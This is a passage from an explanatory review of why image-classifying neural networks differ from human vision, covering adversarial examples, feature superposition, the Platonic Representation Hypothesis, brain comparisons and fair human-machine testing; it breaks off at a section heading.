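Under the fixed rule, no label matched the visible object, yet the new network classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the target class. This is strong evidence that at least some perturbations contain real information about the data. The result is hard to explain if perturbations only exploit accidents in one network's weights.

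Like Shah and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues think perturbations carry over between networks because the networks have learned the same features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

A rule based on non-robust features can still count as a shortcut under Geirhos and colleagues' test-based definition, since it fails where the intended rule works. Ilyas and colleagues disagree with the shortcut view about the cause of the problem, which they attribute to a mismatch between what people count as a small change and what is informative in the data. In the linear example, a shift of 0.06 in every coordinate looks negligible but moves the average by six standard deviations. They conclude that explanations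 of ordinary networks cannot be both faithful and easy for people to understand as long as the networks rely on non-robust features.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced comments from other researchers, published in the online journal Distill. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questioned whether the perturbations contained only non-robust features. A perturbation towards "frog" might add a faint trace of something people could see if it were stronger. Goh estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target experiment. That estimate leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, though it is a lower limit. The fixed-rule experiment is less open to this objection, because its strong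 visible features count against the correct answer.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features of this kind. The standard method changes an image step by step in the direction that most increases a network's preference for the target class. If the target is "plane", this may make a picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding such features, Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, continued to give the correct answer:

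$$\min_{x'}\ L(f,x',y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y).$$

All eleven were copies of ResNet-18 with different starting weights. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of perturbation. In the table, "per pixel" attacks limit the largest change to any colour value and "overall" attacks limit the size of the whole change. The last two columns give the new network's accuracy under the true labels and under the visible-object rule, where the correct answer for an ordinary dog is "frog".

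| Perturbation | Fools the original network | Fools a separately trained network | True labels | Visible-object rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, overall | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, overall | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. They exploit peculiarities of one network, the kind of "bug" that Ilyas and colleagues' title seems to rule out. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the term *adversarial bugs* for such cases. The standard attacks also had mixed results here, since with the per-pixel attack the new network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation. The strength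 of the original finding therefore depends on the method used to make the images.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than useful features. Their argument holds as long as some of the examples come from such features, because networks would then remain vulnerable even after every bug was removed. They also see Nakkiran's results as support for their account of transfer, because other networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not fool them.

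Nakkiran also built a task whose data have no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. A network had to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the examples. A simple rule would still classify the pictures correctly if every pixel changed by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. After ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 examples until it memorised nearly all their labels, changes of 0.01 could make it misclassify pictures. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels later in training must have caused the weakness.

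Nakkiran makes a more basic objection to the definition of non-robust features. Any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs that never occur. Every data set therefore has non-robust features in the formal sense, so their presence is not evidence of anything about the data. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition covers such odd combinations. They rely on the retraining experiments to rule these combinations out, because a network trained on them would not do well on ordinary pictures. The experiments are therefore better evidence for their view than the formal definition is.

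### Artefacts or discoveries

A pattern can predict labels without being useful for anything else. If an attacker stamps a meaningless mark on every training picture of a cat, a network will learn that the mark means "cat". Li and colleagues suspected that non-robust features were similar. They proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several training objectives, including ones that do not involve labels.

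They made robust and non-robust training sets by the activation-matching method and trained networks on them with four objectives: ordinary classification, recognising altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got with the original pictures. Their summary score is the lowest of the four ratios.

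| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Non-robust features worked well for classification but poorly for the other objectives, and adversarial examples made for one objective rarely fooled networks trained on another. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular kind of training. That conclusion depends on their standard of usefulness. Objectives such as filling in patches and removing noise reward a network for capturing patterns that change many pixels by large amounts, so a faint pattern may help little with these objectives even if it reliably indicates a dog. They also extracted the features from classifiers, which may have favored classification.

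Their results also raise doubts about the robust set. Networks that learned from it under the other objectives were barely robust, and even the classifier had only limited robustness against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. Ilyas and colleagues may therefore have removed fewer of the fragile features than their first experiment suggested.

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, thinks the evidence suggests that networks may detect predictively useful features that people cannot interpret. He leaves open whether these features are artefacts or discoveries. An artefact is a regular product of the way a system processes its input. Lens flare, for example, appears predictably in photographs, but the camera produces it and it is not part of the scene. A discovery would be a real regularity in the world that people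 had missed because their senses or concepts were unsuited to it.

People's failure to recognise a feature does not show which of these possibilities is correct. Buckner's longer preprint, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), mentions the use of deep learning to detect planets around distant stars and to predict how proteins fold. A network that found only what people could already see would be of limited value in such fields. But a high score on i.i.d. test data does not prove that a network has discovered a real feature, since it could also get that score by using traces of how people collected or compressed the pictures. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern still predicted the label in pictures from other cameras and collections, and if someone could explain why dogs produce it.

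The question matters in medicine, where a faint pattern might be a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are widespread in medical image sets. A feature that is useful on average can still mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unperturbed test images on which robust networks did better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

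### Interference between internal features

A rival account comes from interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks. It starts from the idea that a network stores each internal feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. This arrangement, called *superposition*, lets a network represent more features than it has units, as long as it can still recover approximately how active each feature is.

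The price is *interference*. Write $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads feature $j$ from the activations $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$, it gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is an error caused by the other features. On ordinary images it is usually small, because only a few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly and choose each change so that the errors add up. If 1,000 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.05, raising each by 0.02 changes the reading for "frog" by $1{,}000\times0.05\times0.02=1$. The network then responds as though a frog feature were fully present.

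Many small shifts add up here, as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' example. But in theirs, each coordinate contained a little information about the correct label, whereas under interference the attacker can use features that have nothing to do with frogs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first tested the idea in very small networks. Vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments and proposed that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their networks had to compress 100 input features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The researchers controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input, because networks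 pack in more features when few are present at once. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and average interference was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence from ImageNet networks. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders approximated activations better in adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 than in the ordinary version, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. Strong adversarial attacks also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings are consistent with interference. But adversarial training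 might make activations easier to approximate for other reasons, for instance because the network drops non-robust features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the form that attacks should take and checked it. In their artificial task, each input had several groups of numbers and the correct answer was the group with the largest sum. They could therefore compute the correct answer after any perturbation and count only attacks that left it unchanged. The network squeezed the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. For a small linear network of this kind, the best perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

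$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the two classes. Attacks found by the usual step-by-step search closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity with it, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

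These experiments also give a different explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features varied independently, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between the features made the networks arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. So an attack can fool many networks even if it contains no useful information about the target class.

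Evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, one for each class, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. Without a narrow layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how much a training penalty on large weights had reduced the number of dimensions in use.

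Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability and is one of several possible causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that their measurements on image classifiers concern the directions of the output classes, not features recovered from earlier layers. It also notes that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the researchers changed the width of the narrow layer. If interference at that layer were the main cause, widening it should have increased robustness. Interference in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, could still be the cause.

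Adversarial training does not always reduce superposition either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how hard the task is for a network of a given size. Adversarial training reduces the number of features when the task is hard for the network, but may increase it when the network has spare capacity.

Both accounts could be true if the features that interfere most are also non-robust. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this with artificial data that had 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary networks dropped none at two of those levels. But the design made this outcome likely. The attacks were more than four times as large as a faint feature's maximum value, so a network under attack could hardly have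 reconstructed those features. The networks also reconstructed inputs rather than classifying them, so there were no labels for the faint features to predict.

### Different predictions

The accounts agree that networks are vulnerable to tiny, coordinated changes, but they lead to different expectations about the details.

| Question | Non-robust features | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| What does a perturbation change? | Faint patterns that predict the target class | Many internal features, often unrelated to the target |
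| Why does it fool other networks? | They learned the same patterns | They arranged their features in similar ways |
| Would more room for internal features help? | Little, if the training data stay the same | Yes, if it reduces overlap |
| Why does robustness reduce accuracy? | The network gives up information about the label | The network can represent fewer features |

Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled pictures fit most directly with the view that networks use real features people cannot see. Gorton and Lewis reply that a perturbation activates interfering combinations of internal features that are themselves useful, so a new network can learn from it. This would work only if the new network's features overlapped in much the same way as the old one's. Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps in networks that had different starting weights but the same design. However, Ilyas and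 colleagues also found that a network could learn from perturbations made using a network of a different design.

If non-robust features make networks easy to fool, a network recognises a dog partly by properties that people do not use, even in an ordinary photograph. If interference is the cause, the network might rely on largely the same features as a person, such as ears, fur and outline, and be easy to fool only because it stores them in overlapping directions. A direct test would be to reduce superposition throughout a full-size image classifier, without changing its training data, and measure whether it became harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

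## The view that better networks come to share human features

Researchers who expect the gap between networks and people to close think there are only a few good ways to represent the world, and that people and networks learn from the same world. They therefore expect that as models and data sets grow, networks will organise pictures in much the same way as one another and as people do.

### Universality and natural abstractions

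In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful internal features, that the connections between these features form circuits people can understand, and that similar features, with similar connections, appear in different networks. They called the third claim *universality*. *Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, lists substantive evidence for the first two claims, such as units that detect curves and units that detect dogs' heads in any pose, but none for universality. Later work supports universality in part. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* looked for concepts in several vision models at once and found some that the models shared and others that only particular models had.

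Universality is a claim only about networks, but John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, described in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, also covers people. It starts from the idea that most systems affect distant parts of the world only through a small amount of information. A kettle contains too many water molecules to track, but its effect on the rest of the kitchen depends on little more than the amount and temperature of the water. Wentworth thinks that such summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many kinds of mind and machine will learn roughly the same ones. In his slides for the Topos Institute, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

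A reader commenting on Wentworth's post objects that languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, although all people have nearly the same kind of brain. This objection is probably stronger for colour words and technical terms than for dogs and cows. A more serious problem here is that the hypothesis is about concepts, not the cues a system uses to apply them. A network could learn a category that matches the human concept of a cow and still recognise cows partly by the grass around them.

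### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. A photograph of a cow in a meadow and its caption come from the same event, but a vision network receives only the photograph and a language model only the caption. If both learn how such events are distributed, they should treat the same pairs of events as similar. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows.

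To test this, Huh and colleagues take $n$ captioned pictures and find each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours, which are the other pictures that the vision network represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions with a language model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{vision}}(i)\cap N_{\text{language}}(i)|}{k}.$$

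Here is an invented example with five pictures and two neighbours each:

| Picture | Nearest two, vision network | Nearest two, language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | horse, barn | barn, horse | 1 |
| Horse | cow, barn | tractor, cow | 0.5 |
| Barn | horse, tractor | cow, horse | 0.5 |
| Tractor | car, barn | horse, car | 0.5 |
| Car | tractor, barn | tractor, horse | 0.5 |

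The score is the average of the last column, 0.6. Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)=2/4=0.5$ on average, so these two agree only slightly more than expected by chance.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and ten neighbours per picture, so the chance score was about 0.01. They compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the score reached only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

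They also compared 78 vision networks with one another. Networks that did well on many of 19 other classification tasks had similar representations, while weaker networks differed more. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of a single design, each trained on a different set of pictures, some synthetic. The weaker networks may therefore have differed partly because they were trained on different pictures.

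### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. A representation that has to serve many tasks must meet more constraints, and fewer representations can meet them all. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. It should lead different networks to the same representation, even when many would fit the data.

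Shah and colleagues blamed the same simplicity bias for making networks ignore good evidence. The two arguments are compatible, because the simplest solution depends on the task. If a network only has to tell cows from camels, the simplest solution may be to detect grass, and every network may converge on that. A network that must also count cows, locate their legs and recognise them in barns needs more than grass. The case for convergence on human features therefore depends heavily on the variety of tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a special purpose may use shortcuts.

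They work out the argument mathematically for an idealised world. A network learns to judge whether two observations, $x_a$ and $x_b$, occurred close together in time or were picked independently. Under mild conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c,$$

where the left side is the similarity of the two representations, $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the observations occur together, and $c$ is a constant. The network thus represents two things as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If each picture and each caption corresponds to exactly one event, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text. A vision network and a language model would then arrive at the same similarities.

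This result implies that convergence would not necessarily remove shortcuts. Suppose that 10% of scenes contain cows, 10% contain grass, and 5% contain both. The ratio in the formula is $0.05/(0.1\times0.1)=5$, so an ideal network represents cows and grass as similar. A perfect model of the world's statistics would therefore include the association that misleads networks about cows on beaches. Whether it caused errors would depend on how a classifier used the representation.

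The assumption that pictures and captions match exactly is also unrealistic, since a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues suggest that the amount of information the two share limits how far agreement can rise. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased agreement.

One of their experiments compares these statistics with human perception. They measured which colours often occurred within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 pictures, and arranged the colours so that those often found together were close. They also arranged colours using language models' representations of 20 colour words. All the arrangements roughly matched a standard colour space designed to reflect how different any two colours look to people. The match is striking, but colour needs only three dimensions, and the features that identify a dog are much harder to capture.

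### Corrections to the measurements

Similarity scores can rise with the size of a network even if nothing else about it changes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which makes chance correlations more likely. Deeper networks have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance. Comparing every layer of a 12-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer network gives 384 pairs.

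Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search over layers. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.17 if $\tau$ is 0.4, for example.

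Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The mutual nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart the items are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

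You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each representation into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then checked which links two models shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally increased with model size. When they also required the link lengths to match closely, agreement fell and the trend with size flattened.

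The score also depends on the number of pictures. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a car may be just the other vehicles. Among millions, a vision network can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that mention the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million candidate pictures. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for a single neighbour. Having more candidates does not automatically cause such a fall, since pairs of vision networks or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model share broad categories but differ on finer distinctions.

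Longer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures with the help of another model, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By then, it had reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision networks on CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure, but only 51–58% on a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities.

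Koepke and colleagues also tested whether agreement with a vision network had continued to rise in newer language models. They compared 55 models and looked at those that beat the strongest one in Huh and colleagues' study on at least one benchmark. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability. They did not scale up the vision and language models together, so they have not ruled out further convergence.

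Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about features. The *disjunction problem* in philosophy of mind is to explain why an internal state that occurs with both cows and grassy fields would represent cows, rather than cows or grass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the correlations used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot settle what a state represents. If nearly all the cows were on grass, a network that groups pictures by animal and one that groups them by background would have many neighbours in common.

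*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of text and images align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects that reality is not a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for networks' representations to converge on it. One can reject that interpretation and still think that networks share features with people.

### Shared features and the brain

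Different networks can learn the same features even when people use other ones. In Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon task, a hundred fully connected networks might all learn to classify by location. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to features that many networks learn but people do not notice. Evidence that better networks come to share human features therefore has to compare networks with people, or at least with human brain activity.

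In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of variation across pictures, in the activations of networks with different designs, tasks and training data. They compared these with human brain activity recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The dimensions that recurred in many networks matched the brain best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain.

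This is good evidence that the features networks have in common with each other overlap with those in the brain. It also suggests that the comparison with fMRI misses most of what a network represents. Fewer than ten dimensions can hardly contain everything a network uses to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, and the missing features could include fragile ones.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the shared dimensions represent. They measured how similarly each of 162 models represented every pair of images in a set of 22,248 object photographs. They described each model's similarities with 50 dimensions and gave each dimension a universality score, which was near 0 if the dimension matched other models' dimensions no better than chance and near 1 if it recurred in all of them. The highest score was 0.54, whereas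 separate runs of the analysis on a single model typically agreed at about 0.84.

Online raters judged what the 64 photographs that scored highest on a dimension had in common. They saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped objects by kind or meaning, sometimes together with appearance. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted both people's similarity judgements and activity in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects.

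Two other results from Mahner and colleagues fit the optimistic view less well. Neither a model's size nor its performance explained how universal its dimensions were, although better networks should share more dimensions if the view is right. Dimensions specific to one model also contributed about as much to its similarities as the universal ones did. A network can therefore have many features that people recognise and still depend on others that people cannot interpret.

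*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared 37 models with fMRI recordings of eight people looking at natural scenes. For each region of the brain's surface, the study measured how similarly different people's brains organised the scenes. Vision models matched the brain best in the regions where people matched one another best. A curve relating the two measures across regions accounted for 94% of the variation ($R^2=0.94$). This figure measures how well the curve fits, not how similar the models are to brains. Some of the relationship may come from measurement quality, since people also agreed more in regions with more reliable recordings.

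Language models matched the brain mainly in one area on its side, which responds to people, animals and movement, and they matched it better there than vision models did. In early visual areas, their similarity to the brain was near zero or negative.

This view has less support at the level of individual pictures. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) reports that the pictures on which people's brains agree are mostly different from those on which vision networks agree. The two agreement scores had little correlation, even in high-level visual regions. Brains and networks may share broad dimensions, such as the one that separates animals from tools, but differ in which pictures produce consistent responses.

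Agreement could also come from shared training data. Most of these networks learned from photographs that people took, usually with an object of interest in view. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement between vision and language models is to be expected because their internet data overlap. Mahner and colleagues found that differences between training sets did not explain universality, but this doesn't rule out an influence common to nearly all the sets. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could also cause convergence. The cause matters for predicting what networks will do with pictures unlike those people usually take, though it may not matter for other practical purposes as long as networks end up with human features.

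### A concept that covers pictures and words

Some single units in networks respond to something very like a human concept. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined CLIP, the network that learned from captioned images. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and pictures of the written word "spider". These inputs have almost no pixels, colours or outlines in common. Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in the human brain that respond to photographs and drawings of a particular famous person and to that person's written name.

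But CLIP was easy to fool with handwritten labels. When Goh and colleagues stuck a label that read "iPod" on an apple, the network classified the apple as an iPod. A person would also read the label but would still recognize the apple.

Learning from captions gave CLIP a broader concept of a spider. That breadth makes the concept seem human, but it probably also causes the mistake. If the word and the object activate the same internal features, the word can replace the object in a classification. Nobody has to search for a special pattern of pixels, and people can easily see and understand the cue. So a network can share human concepts and even human cues without sharing the decision rule, because people also keep track of whether they are looking at a thing or its name.

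### Predictions for larger models

If the view is right, larger networks with more varied training should match people's brain activity and judgements more closely, rely less on shortcuts, and make fewer errors on distorted images. Their remaining errors should increasingly fall on images that people also get wrong. Closer agreement among networks would not be enough to support the view, since they could all be making the same mistakes that people don't make. Huh and colleagues also predict that larger models will exaggerate the biases in their data less, if the data are varied and informative enough.

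The Platonic hypothesis predicts that networks will converge on the statistics of the world, and human vision captures only some of these. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that faint patterns in photographs are real signs of a dog or a frog, a better model of reality should include them. Networks might then become more accurate and more like one another while still using features that people cannot see. Growth would make networks more human only if something also favoured the features people use, such as tasks on which the faint patterns do not help.

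## The view that people and networks have been compared unfairly

The three views described so far are possible explanations for why networks and people respond differently to the same pictures. Some psychologists and computer scientists want to check first whether the difference is real. A person in an experiment sees a picture briefly and would normally describe it in any words that fit. A network receives exact pixel values and has to choose from a fixed list of labels. These test conditions may be why their answers differ. Poor comparisons can also hide real differences, so fairer ones will not always make networks look more human.

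### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when tested. For example, English speakers who know the grammar still get lost in a long, convoluted sentence because they run out of memory.

Psychologists use the distinction when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. Their poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. In other cases, a difference remains even after a fairer test. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

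Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with networks, and suggests three ways. One is to give machines human limits. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and computed adversarial perturbations that still fooled them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the perturbation had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog. Ordinary perturbations can be so small that a standard screen does not display them, so people's failure to notice such a change is no evidence about how their minds process images. Firestone adds that people might be able to use some of these faint patterns if they could see them. However, the retina experiment does not make ordinary networks harder to fool, and Firestone does not expect the eye's limits to explain every case.

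Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give people the same limits as machines. Some networks label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they can only choose from a fixed set of labels, so they cannot answer "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a few of the networks' labels, the participants picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

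Researchers may also overrate the people in a comparison. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses *anthropofabulation* for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, the human error rate usually quoted for ImageNet comes from the better of two annotators.

### A difference that disappeared

Firestone's remaining suggestion is to match the tasks, even if that means giving people and machines different pictures. His example began with an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016), who cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest recognisable crop and a slightly reduced version of it, the share of people who answered correctly fell by 0.71 on average, while the accuracy of computer vision systems on the same crops fell by only 0.14. Ullman and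 colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the machines lacked.

But they had chosen the crops by looking for the point at which people failed. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search with a network in place of the people:

1. Start with a picture to whose correct label the network gives a probability above 0.5.
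2. Make several slightly smaller or coarser versions, and keep the one the network recognises best.
3. Repeat until the probability is below 0.5 for every new version.
4. Subtract the best of these last probabilities from the probability for the picture they came from.

On Ullman and colleagues' photographs, the network's confidence dropped by 0.99 on average. For a picture of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. This is not quite the same measure as the 0.71 for people, which is a share of people. Still, the network's confidence did collapse suddenly, so the claim that only people show a sudden collapse was wrong.

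The network and the people needed different crops, though. Firestone considers this a minor difference, like a child's preference for stickers over money, because the process could be similar even if the features are not. That is reasonable if the question is whether networks process images in a fundamentally different way. But the difference in crops is the more important finding for deciding whether networks use the features people use, and it remained in the fairer test.

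### Checks in both directions

Funke and colleagues recommend that researchers isolate the property they want to study, align the conditions for people and networks, and ask whether a mechanism that is sufficient for a task is also necessary for it. They also recommend testing whether a result holds beyond the original task and watching for human bias in the design and interpretation of experiments.

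One of their experiments weakens an example that Firestone had offered of a deep difference between people and networks. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes in a picture were the same, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was no better than chance after a million examples. Firestone thought that none of his three adjustments could explain this failure, because the task was simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers.

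The networks had at most six layers, however. Funke and colleagues used ResNet-50, a much deeper network already trained on ImageNet. It reached high accuracy on these problems with 28,000 examples, so networks of this general type can learn the task. Firestone mentions the result but calls the method inefficient. With only 1,000 examples, ResNet-50 did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones. People learn such tasks from far fewer examples, but they come to the experiment after a lifetime of comparing things. The experiment can't show how much of their advantage comes from that practice and how much from a better design.

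Another experiment showed that a network can outscore people without using their method. The task was to tell whether a line formed a closed outline, with other line fragments scattered around it. People were right 88% of the time and ResNet-50 99.95%. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when Funke and colleagues changed the thickness or colour of the lines, which should hardly affect a person. This suggests that the network was not following the line all the way round, as people are believed to do.

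The researchers then trained BagNet-33, a network that classifies images from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, without information about how the patches fit together. It was right almost 90% of the time. The scattered fragments had been drawn with long segments only, so a loose end on a short segment indicated an open outline. When the fragments also had short segments, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 apparently relied on something else. The tests ruled out the obvious human method and this shortcut, but they did not identify the rule that ResNet-50 had learned.

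### The dispute over benchmarks

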